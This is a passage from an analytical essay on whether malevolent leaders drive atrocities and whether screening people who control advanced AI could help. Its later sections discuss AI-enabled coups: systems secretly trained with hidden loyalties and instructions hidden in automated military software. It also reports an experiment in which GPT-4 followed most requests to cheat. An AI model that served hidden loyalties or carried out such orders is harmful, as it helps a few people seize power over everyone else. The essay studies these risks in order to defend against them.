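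Hindsight makes leaders' personalities harder to judge. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that journalists and historians may see more signs of a dark personality in leaders who did great harm, and overlook them in leaders who did good. They also point out that contemporaries often misjudged the harmful leaders. Neville Chamberlain trusted Hitler, and Churchill remarked that Chamberlain had been wrong about Hitler but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin. Althaus and Baumann note that some of the contemporary praise may have been diplomacy, but they conclude that dark traits are hard to detect. But contemporaries would also have missed the signs if there were few to see and biographers read more into them later because they knew what these men had done.

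The argument also lacks a comparison with dark leaders who committed no atrocity. Suppose historians could rate 200 autocrats, of whom ten committed mass killing, and six of those ten had very dark personalities. If 40 of the 200 had such personalities, 15 percent of the dark autocrats committed mass killing, compared with 2.5 percent of the others, and dark traits would look very dangerous. But if 120 of the 200 had them, the rate would be 5 percent in both groups, and the traits would make no difference. A list of only the ten killers would include six dark personalities in either case. If ruthless people do have an advantage in gaining power, as Althaus and Baumann believe, dark personalities will also be common among autocrats who committed no atrocity, and finding them among the worst dictators will be weaker evidence that the traits lead to atrocity.

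Althaus and Baumann compare Stalin with other rulers. Nikita Khrushchev and Mikhail Gorbachev broadly shared his ideology but did far less harm, and some autocrats, such as Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, pursued relatively beneficial policies. These cases suggest that neither Marxism-Leninism nor autocracy is enough to produce a Stalin. They are weaker evidence about the role of personality, because Khrushchev and Gorbachev also governed in different circumstances. When they took power, Soviet farms had already been collectivised and the elite remembered Stalin's purges.

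Althaus and Baumann think extremist ideologies have plausibly had a much bigger impact on history than individual personalities. They focus on personality partly because tens of millions of people already oppose dangerous ideologies or work for political stability, and they expect extra effort to achieve more where fewer people are working. That may be a good reason to study personality, but it isn't evidence about what caused the Holocaust.

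### What happens when a leader dies

The argument holds only if it matters who is in charge. This is hard to test because countries often change leaders when things are already going badly or well. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents. The timing of such deaths is more or less random relative to the country's economy, so a sustained economic change afterwards is more likely to be due to the change of leader.

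Jones and Olken looked at 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, since unrest might have caused both the assassination and a change in the economy. Of the other 77 deaths, 57 had usable data. For each of these, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

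If leaders made no difference, growth would change no more across these deaths than it does at other times. Jones and Olken measured this with a ratio that should equal 1 if leaders don't matter, and found 1.312. Chance alone would produce a result this strong about 6 percent of the time by one of their tests and 2 percent by the other. Annual growth in these countries had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so the ratio implies an effect of

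6 × √((1.312 − 1) / 5) ≈ 1.5 percentage points a year

for a leader who is one standard deviation better than another, if the quality of one leader is unrelated to that of the next. That is a large effect, because an economy growing 1.5 points faster ends up about 16 percent bigger after ten years.

The effect came from autocracies. Among the 29 autocrats who died, the ratio was 1.621, which implies 2.1 percentage points. The deaths of 22 democratic leaders had no detectable effect, though a modest one could easily be missed in a sample that small. Effects were especially strong in the nine autocracies that had no political parties. Jones and Olken conclude that individuals matter most where institutions do little to restrain them.

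This supports only part of the argument about malevolent leaders. Jones and Olken measured growth, not cruelty or personality. They found no unusual change in wars or civil wars after leaders died, though they warn that conflicts may be too rare for their test to detect one. Growth did not change on average after a death either, since successors were as likely to be worse as better. Removing an autocrat without regard to who comes next is therefore risky.

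Later work suggests that leaders matter as a group, but nobody can say with confidence how much a particular leader did. In *Leadership or luck?*, Berry and Fowler (2021) developed a new test to separate the effects of leaders from chance, and again found significant effects of political leaders, particularly outside democracies. But *Leader Value Added* finds few individual leaders whose contributions stand out statistically, and no more often in autocracies than in democracies. It also finds that average growth during a leader's time in office is largely useless for judging that leader's contribution, which is a reason to distrust striking cases such as China, where growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent afterwards.

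### Small groups that plan mass killing

Valentino (2013) argues in *Final Solutions* that the impetus for mass killing usually comes from a relatively small group of powerful leaders, who often carry it out without the active support of the wider society. He thinks ethnic hatred, undemocratic government and social breakdown matter much less than most people assume. In his view, leaders choose mass killing as a strategy for achieving political or military goals.

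If Valentino is right, leaders need some men who will kill and a public that does not stop them, but they don't need millions of people to hate the victims. This fits the Holocaust fairly well, since even the more than 100,000 German perpetrators Goldhagen estimated were a tiny share of the population. Rwanda fits less well. Extremists in the government drove the genocide, but so many Hutu men took part that the extremists must have had a great deal of active support.

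The Wilson Quarterly's *Final Solutions*, a review of Valentino's book, objects that he plays down the origins of leaders' goals. The Nazis planned the death camps meticulously, but their goal was to rid Europe of Jews, which makes no sense without antisemitism. This objection is compatible with Valentino's claim about numbers, because a few fanatics can command many indifferent men. But it counts against treating the leaders as strategists who would have given up the killing if an easier policy had been available.

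Some leaders may use mass killing to protect themselves from rivals. Van der Maat, in *Genocidal Consolidation*, notes that in about 40 percent of episodes of mass violence, including those in Rwanda and Cambodia, the victims lived in areas that the government already controlled securely. Killing them could not deprive guerrillas of support, so scholars had tended to explain the killing by the leaders' ideology. Van der Maat proposes instead that leaders use such violence in struggles within the elite, where it may help them stay in power even when it looks militarily pointless.

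A leader can act on any of these motives without being a sadist. One who has a minority killed to secure his position is cruel whether or not he enjoys it. Althaus and Baumann reserve the word "malevolent" for people with highly elevated dark traits, who might or might not turn out to be over-represented among the leaders responsible for genocides. Their theory would explain nothing if the word covered every leader who fails to value other people's well-being, because malevolent leaders would then be behind every genocide by definition.

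*Revolutionary Leaders and Mass Killing* (Kim, 2018) comes closer to a proper comparison because its data, from 1955 to 2004, include leaders who killed nobody. Leaders who came to power through revolution were more likely than others to begin a genocide or a politicide, which is the mass killing of political opponents. Kim attributes this partly to the leaders themselves, who tend to be more committed to transforming society, readier to take risks and more inclined to think that violence works. But these leaders also command loyal, disciplined organisations built during the struggle, so the result doesn't show how much the leaders' own traits matter. Kim did not measure sadism or psychopathy either.

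### One hundred people in a square

An initiator doesn't need to hold office. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) showed mathematically how one person's action can set off a crowd. Granovetter assumed each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in.

In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. One person has a threshold of 0 and will start without any encouragement. Another has a threshold of 1, another of 2, and so on up to 99. When the first person breaks a window, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, followed by the person with a threshold of 2. Eventually all 100 are rioting, although 99 of them would have done nothing alone.

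If the person with a threshold of 0 stays at home, there is no violence, because the other 99 people are all waiting for somebody else to go first.

Granovetter varied the example by replacing the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The initiator then breaks a window and nobody follows. Granovetter imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens around a demented troublemaker. Yet the two crowds are almost identical, so it is risky to infer what people are like from what their group did. The same caution applies when comparing a village that joined a massacre with a neighbouring one that did not.

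Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state the general condition in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*. Everyone joins if, for every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L people have a threshold of L or lower. In the original crowd, exactly L + 1 people do, which is the minimum required.

Two extra initiators make the crowd much harder to stop. Suppose three people have a threshold of 0, and one person has each threshold from 1 to 99, as before. Now L + 3 people have a threshold of L or lower. If the police keep one or two initiators at home, whoever remains still starts the riot, the person with a threshold of 1 joins in, and it spreads to everyone present. To keep the riot from starting, the police have to find all three initiators.

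Large groups are also more likely to contain an initiator. If one person in 100 would start violence unprompted, a random crowd of 100 has about a 37 percent chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of containing no such person. For a crowd of 500, the chance is about 0.7 percent.

Real people are also less predictable than Granovetter assumed. Macy and Evtushenko gave each person a probability of acting instead of a fixed trigger. In one version of their model, the probability is

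1 / (1 + e^(0.2 × (T − L))),

where T is the person's threshold and L is the share of the group already acting, both in percent. When nobody has acted yet, someone with a threshold of 1 has a 45 percent chance of acting anyway, and someone with a threshold of 10 has a 12 percent chance. Applied to the 99 people left after the only initiator stays at home, the formula gives an average of about three people who act in the first round. In Macy and Evtushenko's simulations, such chance beginnings sometimes set off groups that had too few initiators, and randomness had much more effect in groups of 1,000 than in groups of ten.

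As Macy and Evtushenko point out, Granovetter's article did not test the model against real events, and nobody knows how thresholds were distributed before any actual massacre. A threshold depends on what a person expects to gain or lose by joining, and is not a personality trait. A drunk, a zealot and a sadist can therefore all have a threshold of 0, and a promise that nobody will face prosecution can lower everyone's threshold at once. Making such a promise is one way a leader can be more dangerous than a man in the crowd. In Rwanda, recruiters went to men's homes instead of waiting for them to follow their neighbours.

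Refusal may spread in the same way. At Józefów, others handed in their rifles only after one man had stepped forward, and most of Milgram's participants refused to continue once two fellow teachers had. A few people who act first can restrain a group as well as incite it, although far too few men refused at Józefów to prevent the massacre.

### Does power attract cruel people or change them?

Cruel rulers may have been cruel before they gained power, or power may have made them cruel. Althaus and Baumann think both happen. For the first explanation, they cite research linking dark traits, especially narcissism and Machiavellianism, with a desire for power and status. Experts also rate politicians with autocratic tendencies as higher in dark traits than the average politician, though Althaus and Baumann warn that the experts may be biased.

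*What is malevolence?* points out that impulsive, antisocial behaviour makes it harder to gain and keep power, so the worst psychopaths in prison studies are unlikely to reach high office. Narcissists, by contrast, can make a charming first impression. Among people with dark traits, those most likely to rise would then be callous or vain but able to control themselves.

The order of events is good evidence in some individual cases. Hitler published his hatred of Jews and his admiration for force in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he became chancellor, so power can't have created them. It did give him the means to act on them, and it removed people who might have restrained him.

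Experiments provide better evidence that power changes people, because researchers can give power to some participants and not to others. Samuel Bendahan and colleagues (2015) had leaders divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could take more for themselves by choosing options that left the group as a whole worse off. Those with more followers, or with more freedom in how to divide the money, did so more often. In a second experiment, honest people behaved better at first, but power still corrupted them. However, the only harm in these experiments was lost money, which is much less serious than torture.

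If absolute power corrupts absolutely, and rulers grow steadily worse in office, economic growth should improve more after a long-serving leader dies than after a new one does. Jones and Olken found that neither a leader's age nor time in office predicted the change in growth, even after they accounted for whether the country was an autocracy. But a ruler could become crueller without damaging the economy, or could change in the first year and stay the same afterwards.

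To learn whether power changes real rulers' character or merely frees them from having to hide it, researchers would have to measure the same people before they took office and again later, along with rivals who never took office. A biography of an ageing tyrant can't settle the question without such measurements.

### Fanaticism and unchecked power

Althaus and several co-authors have since argued that ideological fanaticism is a danger in its own right. They define it as absolute certainty, hatred of an enemy group seen as evil, and a willingness to use any means. They count it as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, measured by deaths from deliberate mass violence. The exceptions are the First World War and King Leopold's rule in the Congo, where the main motive was greed.

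Fanaticism and dark traits are distinct, though one person can have both. Many fanatics are willing to die for their cause, whereas people high in dark traits generally look after themselves. *What is malevolence?* describes Stalin as probably high in dark traits, yet notes that he repeatedly risked death and imprisonment to advance communism. This makes it very hard to say whether his ideology or his personality was more to blame. Althaus and Baumann suspect that dark traits lead people to dangerous ideologies more often than such ideologies produce dark traits, because personality changes less easily than belief. The studies they cite found that people with darker traits express more support for political violence, but did not establish which causes the other.

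Many specialists agree that ideology matters. *Rethinking the Role of Ideology in Mass Atrocities* (Leader Maynard, 2014) reports that Straus has identified ideology and armed conflict as the two factors that recent explanations of mass political violence stress most. Kim's finding about revolutionary leaders also supports this view. The count of eight in ten is weaker support than it may seem. Deciding what "drove" a war requires judgement, and the count leaves out fanatical movements that killed few people, just as lists of dictators leave out dark leaders who committed no atrocity. The count also depends on the starting date, since beginning in 1800 excludes the Mongol conquests and much of Europe's conquest of the Americas.

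Critics of the emphasis on fanaticism use those cases to argue that imbalances of power explain more. The Mongols had a superior way of fighting, and Europeans had better weapons than the people whose land they took. On this view, the strong do terrible things to the weak because they can, and ideology is mostly an excuse. But great power often goes unused. Unequal power makes mass killing possible, but someone must also want it or not mind it. In the 1990s, for example, the United States was far stronger than any rival but did not exterminate its weaker neighbours.

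Limits on rulers' power are easier to measure than rulers' motives. Gates and Aydin (2008), in *From Repression to Genocide*, report from their earlier research that institutional limits on executive power are particularly effective in reducing mass killing. Wide political participation without such limits made governments more likely to target civilians. This fits Jones and Olken's finding that individual leaders have the largest effects where they face few restraints. Restraints should help whether a ruler is a sadist, a fanatic or a frightened opportunist. The cause may partly run the other way, because leaders who intend to kill have a strong reason to remove the restraints first. In March 1933, years before the mass murder of the Jews began, Hitler had the German parliament hand over its power to make laws.

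## Could screening individuals keep malevolent people from controlling advanced AI?

Limits on a ruler's power help whatever the ruler is like. As a further safeguard, Althaus and Baumann propose keeping people with very strong dark traits from gaining power. They want psychologists to develop measures of malevolence that people can't easily cheat on. Organisations could then use them to screen candidates for positions of great influence, such as head of government or chief executive.

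Althaus and Baumann also worry that a malevolent person in charge of building a very powerful AI system might ignore signs that it was unsafe, since dark traits are associated with risk-taking. If the system worked as intended, it might help that person take over a country or the world and never give up control. Some methods of training AI rely on people to judge how the system should behave, and Althaus and Baumann would screen those people too. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a short profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests making "non-malevolence" a condition of holding political office or having influence over powerful technologies. It adds that very little work on the problem exists.

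### Ways of detecting malevolence

Questionnaires are the cheapest method and the easiest to cheat on, because an applicant can guess what an employer wants to hear about hurting people. *How much can people fake on the dark triad?* (Walker, Double et al., 2022) pooled experiments in which some people answered honestly and others tried to make a good impression. Psychopathy scores were 0.40 standard deviations lower among those trying to look good, enough to make a person of average psychopathy appear less psychopathic than about two-thirds of people. Studies of narcissism and Machiavellianism were too few to pool, and their results were inconsistent.

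Faking may raise some scores. In an experiment by Bojana Dinić and Irena Boskovic, 104 people in Serbia filled in a dark tetrad questionnaire twice, once honestly and once as if applying for a job. Dolan (2026) reports in *People hide psychopathy but highlight narcissism when trying to look good* that scores for psychopathy and sadism fell, Machiavellianism stayed the same and narcissism rose. The participants may have thought that employers like grandiose self-confidence. A company that rejected applicants with high narcissism scores would then turn away some people who were only trying to sound capable. The experiment was small, most of the participants were young women, and nobody was applying for a real job.

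Real applicants also fake their answers. *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures* (2006) found that applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness than non-applicants, but some of that difference could be real, since conscientious people may apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* avoids this problem by pooling 20 studies that tested the same people both as applicants and when little was at stake. People gave moderately more flattering answers when they were applying.

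An employer could instead ask people who have worked or lived with the candidate. They have observed him for years, and some have seen how he treats people who can do nothing for him. But Althaus and Baumann warn that a malevolent person may have charmed his associates, or may bribe or manipulate them into lying. Walker and MacCann (2024), in *Faking good and bad on self-reports versus informant-reports of Dark Triad personality*, tested how far people will distort the truth for a friend. They randomly assigned 834 students to rate either themselves or a friend under one of three instructions: to answer honestly, to answer as if the person being rated really wanted a job, or to answer as if that person wanted to avoid one.

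Students trying to help a friend get the job rated the friend 0.86 standard deviations less callous than honest raters did. Those who wanted the job for themselves lowered their own callousness ratings by only 0.30. On most other scales, people faked about as much for a friend as for themselves. When they tried to keep the friend from getting the job, they raised one of the psychopathy ratings by more than three standard deviations, so a referee with a grudge could easily keep a good candidate from being hired. Because the students were following instructions and no friend's career was at stake, the experiment shows how much referees can distort their ratings but doesn't show how much they usually do.

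Background checks look at what a person has done. A history of betraying business partners is harder to hide than an opinion about betrayal. Investigators who vet someone for a top-secret clearance in the United States interview current and former spouses, colleagues, friends and neighbours, and review medical and psychiatric records. Some candidates also take a polygraph test. Althaus and Baumann point out that people would not accept this invasion of privacy for a routine job but do accept it when the stakes are high enough. But a background check can miss someone who has behaved well only because he has never had enough power to get away with behaving badly. It also depends partly on interviews, and *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most job applicants fake at least to some degree in selection interviews.

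Brain measures might be the hardest to cheat on. A candidate could watch someone in pain while a scanner or scalp electrodes recorded signs of pleasure or a lack of distress. Nobody has a reliable test like this, and Althaus and Baumann think developing one would probably require substantial scientific progress. Researchers would need known examples of malevolent people, and the obvious choice is diagnosed psychopaths, many of whom came to a psychiatrist's attention because they had committed crimes or could not manage their lives. A test based on their brains might pick out impulsive offenders but pass a patient, well-organised sadist. It might also flag an experienced trauma surgeon who has learned to stay calm around people in pain.

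Screeners could also give candidates tasks without telling them which trait the tasks measure, which can make the tests hard to cheat on. Althaus and Baumann read only a little of the research on such tests, but the few that exist seemed to have low validity, meaning they measured the traits poorly.

### One thousand candidates

Even a good test would make many mistakes, because malevolent people are rare. Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs that would give them great influence over an advanced AI system, that 20 of them (2 percent) are malevolent, and that the test detects 80 percent of the malevolent applicants and clears 90 percent of the others. *What is malevolence?* gives a similar minimum rate for psychopathy and for narcissistic personality disorder, although any such figure depends on the cutoff. No existing test is known to be this accurate with applicants who are trying to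 beat it.

The test flags 16 of the 20 malevolent applicants and misses 4. It also flags 98 of the 980 others, so 86 percent of the 114 people it flags are not malevolent.

The company now gives 50 people access to the system. If it picks them at random from all 1,000 applicants, the chance that at least one is malevolent is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

If it picks them from the 886 people who passed the test, of whom 882 are not malevolent, the chance is

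1 − (882/886)⁵⁰ ≈ 20 percent.

This is a large improvement, but a one-in-five chance is still alarming if any one of the 50 could do irreversible harm alone. The result also depends on how many applicants are malevolent. People with dark traits tend to want power, so they may be more common among applicants than in the population. If 5 percent of applicants were malevolent, the test would reduce the chance of at least one being among the 50 from 92 percent to 44 percent.

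Faking makes the results worse. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve in each group and that only the malevolent applicants fake. The reduction of 0.40 standard deviations is the average effect Walker, Double and their colleagues found for psychopathy, and the reduction of 0.86 is how much students lowered a friend's callousness score to get the friend a job.

| What the 20 malevolent applicants do | Number caught | Chance of at least one among the 50 |
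|---|---|---|
| Apply where there is no test | 0 | 64% |
| Answer honestly | 16 | 20% |
| Lower their scores by 0.40 standard deviations | 13 | 31% |
| Lower their scores by 0.86 standard deviations | 10 | 44% |
| Score just like everyone else | 2 | 64% |

If the malevolent applicants manage to score just like everyone else, the company turns away 98 suitable people and is no safer than before.

Faking is a problem if malevolent people do it more than others, or do it better. If all applicants lowered their scores by the same amount, the company could simply lower its pass mark to match. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous of them to have the motive, cunning and self-control to avoid detection. The Serbian experiment suggests that cunning people may not need to exaggerate much. When trying to impress, people high in Machiavellianism inflated their warmth and good behaviour less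 than others did, possibly because they realised that too much virtue looks suspicious.

Using several tests would help if they made different mistakes. If the company added a second test that was as accurate as the first but had unrelated errors, it could reject anyone who failed either. This would catch 19 of the 20 malevolent applicants and reduce the chance of having one among the 50 to about 5 percent, but it would also reject 186 suitable people. In practice the errors would probably be related, since someone who can charm an interviewer has probably charmed their colleagues too.

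### Misuse and discrimination

A government could use such tests against its opponents. Althaus and Baumann fear that officials might falsely brand political rivals as psychopaths, but with the test in the example, they wouldn't have to falsify the results. About one in ten non-malevolent people would fail, so a government that tested 200 opposition politicians could expect to disqualify about 20 of them while following the rules.

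An accurate test could also help someone looking for cruel people. Greece's military police screened conscripts for aggression because it wanted aggressive men. A ruler who needed officers to torture prisoners could test candidates for callousness and hire those who scored highest. Making the test harder to cheat on would also make it more useful for this purpose.

Some groups would fail screening more often than others. Men score higher than women on dark traits on average, so a fixed cut-off would exclude more men. Autistic people tend to score lower on some kinds of empathy, but Althaus and Baumann note that they are no more malevolent than average. A test that relied heavily on empathy could therefore exclude autistic people who pose no danger. A more general objection is that it is unfair to judge people by traits they can't change when they have done nothing wrong. Althaus and Baumann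 reply that employers and schools already select people partly for innate traits such as intelligence.

That reply is stronger for a few extremely powerful jobs than for ordinary work. Nobody has a right to control a dangerous technology, and a rejected candidate can still have a good career. But Althaus and Baumann worry that accepting tests for malevolence could encourage personality testing everywhere. A clerk who loses a job because a test with a 10 percent error rate got them wrong has a much stronger complaint.

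It is also unclear who would make the most powerful people take the test. A company can screen a new engineer, but the founder who controls the company decides whether to screen anyone. In the Australian SAS, established sergeants and corporals had a large say in who joined, so a selection process can end up controlled by the people it should keep out. Althaus and Baumann hope that candidates for very influential positions would volunteer for tests to prove they could be trusted, and that the tests would be valuable even if only a few companies or departments adopted them. Voters or investors might reward candidates for volunteering, but they might also prefer a leader they thought would be ruthless on their behalf.

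### The people who would still obey

Screening would do little about ordinary people who carry out cruel orders. When Milgram's participants could hear the learner protest from another room, 62.5 percent continued to the highest shock. If 1,000 employees behaved like them, 625 would obey a harmful order. Removing the 20 most malevolent would leave at least 605 of the remaining 980 obeying, or 61.7 percent, even if all 20 would have obeyed. Removing all 114 people who failed the test would still leave at least 57.7 percent obeying.

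The case for screening therefore rests on the people who would order violence or start it without orders. Brereton blamed a small number of patrol commanders for the killings he investigated in Afghanistan, and keeping those men out of command might have prevented most of the killings. Screening a whole workforce in the hope that its members would disobey such orders would waste effort.

A test for dark traits would pass some people who might start an atrocity. A fanatic may be generous, honest and willing to die for others on his own side, and an official with ordinary traits may order killings because he fears losing power. Screening would give a false sense of security if people took a pass as proof that someone was safe to obey.

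### When machines carry out the orders

Past atrocities needed many helpers. Rwanda's extremists relied on well over 100,000 people to take part in attacks, and the Nazi state needed policemen, guards, drivers and clerks. Leaders had to recruit, pay, persuade or frighten these people. Some refused, and others told outsiders what was happening.

AI systems that can do the work of police and soldiers could free a leader from depending on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways this dependence constrains governments. A government can't treat its forces too badly, or do too much harm to the people they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders. Automation would weaken both constraints, and better surveillance might allow a government to stop protests before they grew large enough to matter.

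*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to dictators, who now need other people to perform the key functions of the state. AI that followed a dictator's commands could perform those functions instead. The paper also warns that someone could take over an automated army through political manoeuvres, hacking, or instructions an insider had hidden in the software.

Someone who wants to seize power might also need fewer accomplices. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines an executive at an AI company who, along with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's newest system. Without proper oversight, they could use it to gather power. A traditional coup requires many conspirators, any of whom may inform on the others. If each had a 3 percent chance of doing so, a plot with 100 members would have about a 5 percent chance of staying secret,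 and a plot with five members would have about an 86 percent chance.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identified three main risks. Leaders could build an AI workforce that was loyal to them personally rather than to their institution. Someone could secretly train a system to serve him while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that was exceptionally good at tasks such as planning, persuasion and hacking. The conspirators would not all have to be malevolent, but a malevolent leader with such AI would be in a much stronger position than one who had to win over an army.

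Human refusal has given people only limited protection. The policemen who refused to shoot at Józefów did not prevent the massacre, and leaders usually found enough people who would obey. The need for many helpers still constrained rulers, because a ruler who lost the support of most of his soldiers could not replace them quickly. Automated forces would remove this constraint. The character of the few people in control would then matter more relative to everyone else's, which strengthens the argument for screening those few.

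### An experiment on delegating dishonesty

This argument assumes that AI will carry out orders that many people would refuse. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested something similar with small acts of cheating, in 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants in total. In the first, 597 people played a game in which they privately saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so reporting a six every time paid the most.

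The researchers randomly assigned participants to report the rolls themselves or to have a computer program do it. Of those who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest, compared with about 75 percent of those who specified what number the program should report for each roll. About half of those who trained the program by choosing between honest and dishonest sets of examples were honest, as were about 15 percent of those who only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second experiment, 801 people could decide whether to use the program, and about half did. Their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

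People seem to find it easier to cheat when they can ask for a result without saying how to get it. Some participants who chose a middle setting on the dial may not have seen it as a request to lie, although changing the labels at its ends made no important difference. If the same is true of more serious harms, a minister who told an AI system to "restore order" in a rebellious province might feel less responsible than one who had to order soldiers to shoot.

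In the next experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions in ordinary language for another person and for an AI model. Another 975 people acted as the human helpers and earned a bonus for following the instructions. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, the human helpers complied with 42 percent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and OpenAI's GPT-4 complied with 93 percent. The researchers then repeated the comparison with a game about tax evasion, in which the tax went to the Red Cross. Humans complied with 26 percent of the fully dishonest requests and the model with 61 percent.

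In the die game, participants asked machines to cheat no more often than they asked people to, and in the tax game they asked machines only slightly more often. The difference came mainly from the helpers, since many of the human helpers gave up a bonus rather than lie for someone else.

Three newer models behaved much like GPT-4. Köbis and colleagues also tried adding reminders and prohibitions. The most effective was a sentence at the end of the user's instructions that explicitly forbade misreporting the die rolls. General statements about fairness and integrity worked less well. But nobody can write a specific prohibition for every possible wrong in advance, and in a dictatorship, the person giving the orders might also choose the prohibitions.

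Lying about a die roll to earn a few cents is very different from torturing a prisoner. Models often refuse obviously dangerous requests, and they complied less in the tax game, where the dishonesty was more familiar. The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, so the percentages don't describe today's systems. Still, the experiments show that replacing people with machines can remove refusals that an organisation relies on without realising it.

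Developers can train AI to refuse harmful orders, perhaps more reliably than people do. But while some human soldiers refuse an order that others obey, thousands of copies of one model are likely to respond in much the same way. Nearly all may refuse or nearly all may obey, depending on their training. Köbis and colleagues also found that people who could choose a helper by its record preferred dishonest helpers, and picked fully dishonest machines more often than fully dishonest humans. A malevolent leader could similarly look for a system that never refuses.

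### Shared control, audits and protected refusal

Organisations can also reduce the harm any one person can do, most simply by requiring two people to approve a dangerous command. If 2 percent of eligible approvers are malevolent, and only they would approve the command, the chance that two people chosen at random would both approve it is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04 percent. By comparison, the chance that a single person who has passed the test is malevolent is 0.45 percent.

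Shared control works much less well if the second person is likely to give in. Suppose a malevolent manager needs approval from a subordinate, and ordinary subordinates obey as often as Milgram's participants did. The chance that the manager is malevolent and gets the approval is

0.02 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.625) ≈ 1.3 percent,

which is not much better than having no second person at all. If only 10 percent of ordinary subordinates would obey, as in Milgram's version with two rebellious peers, the chance falls to about 0.24 percent. The second person should therefore have a different boss, and should know that colleagues will support a refusal.

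The United States combines vetting with shared control of its nuclear weapons. Its Personnel Reliability Program checks the background and health of people who work with the weapons, and supervisors keep watching them for problems afterward. Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon. These precautions apply to crews and technicians, who have little discretion over whether the weapons are used, but not to the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear strike and does not have to pass a psychological test.

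Existing rules for AI have a similar gap. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, asks companies to run background checks on staff who could get access to an unreleased model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. These checks are mainly meant to prevent theft and sabotage, and they won't stop a malevolent chief executive who is fully entitled to use the model. Testing people in such positions for malevolence is still only a proposal, and Althaus and Baumann note that most government positions don't require a personality test either.

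Outside auditors could check who has used a system, what they asked it to do, and whether someone has secretly trained it to be loyal to them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend audits for such hidden loyalties, clear rules against AI helping with a coup, and sharing the most powerful capabilities among several institutions. Audits have an advantage over screening because they look for harmful conduct, whatever its motive. Köbis and colleagues point out that giving a task to a machine may leave more evidence than giving it to a person, which may also make an auditor's work easier. But auditors may be no more independent than Milgram's subordinate if the company can dismiss them or choose which records they see.

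Employees need protection if they are to refuse orders or report what they see. After My Lai, officers weakened Hugh Thompson's complaint as they passed it on. A 2025 California law forbids AI developers from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous way to report them. Protecting employees who refuse a task is harder, because a manager can quietly give it to someone else.

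Shared control and audits slow down urgent decisions, give more people a chance to leak or steal the technology, and can fail if the members of a small group trust each other too much. Screening could make these safeguards work better. A company that required three people to approve dangerous commands would have good reason to check all three carefully, and it could accept a test that wrongly flagged many people because it needed so few to pass.

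Protecting people who refuse orders will matter less if machines do most of the work, because fewer people will be in a position to refuse. The AI system would then have to refuse some orders, including orders from its owners. Those refusals would offer little protection if one owner could retrain the system alone, so sharing the power to change its behavior is at least as important as sharing the power to use it.
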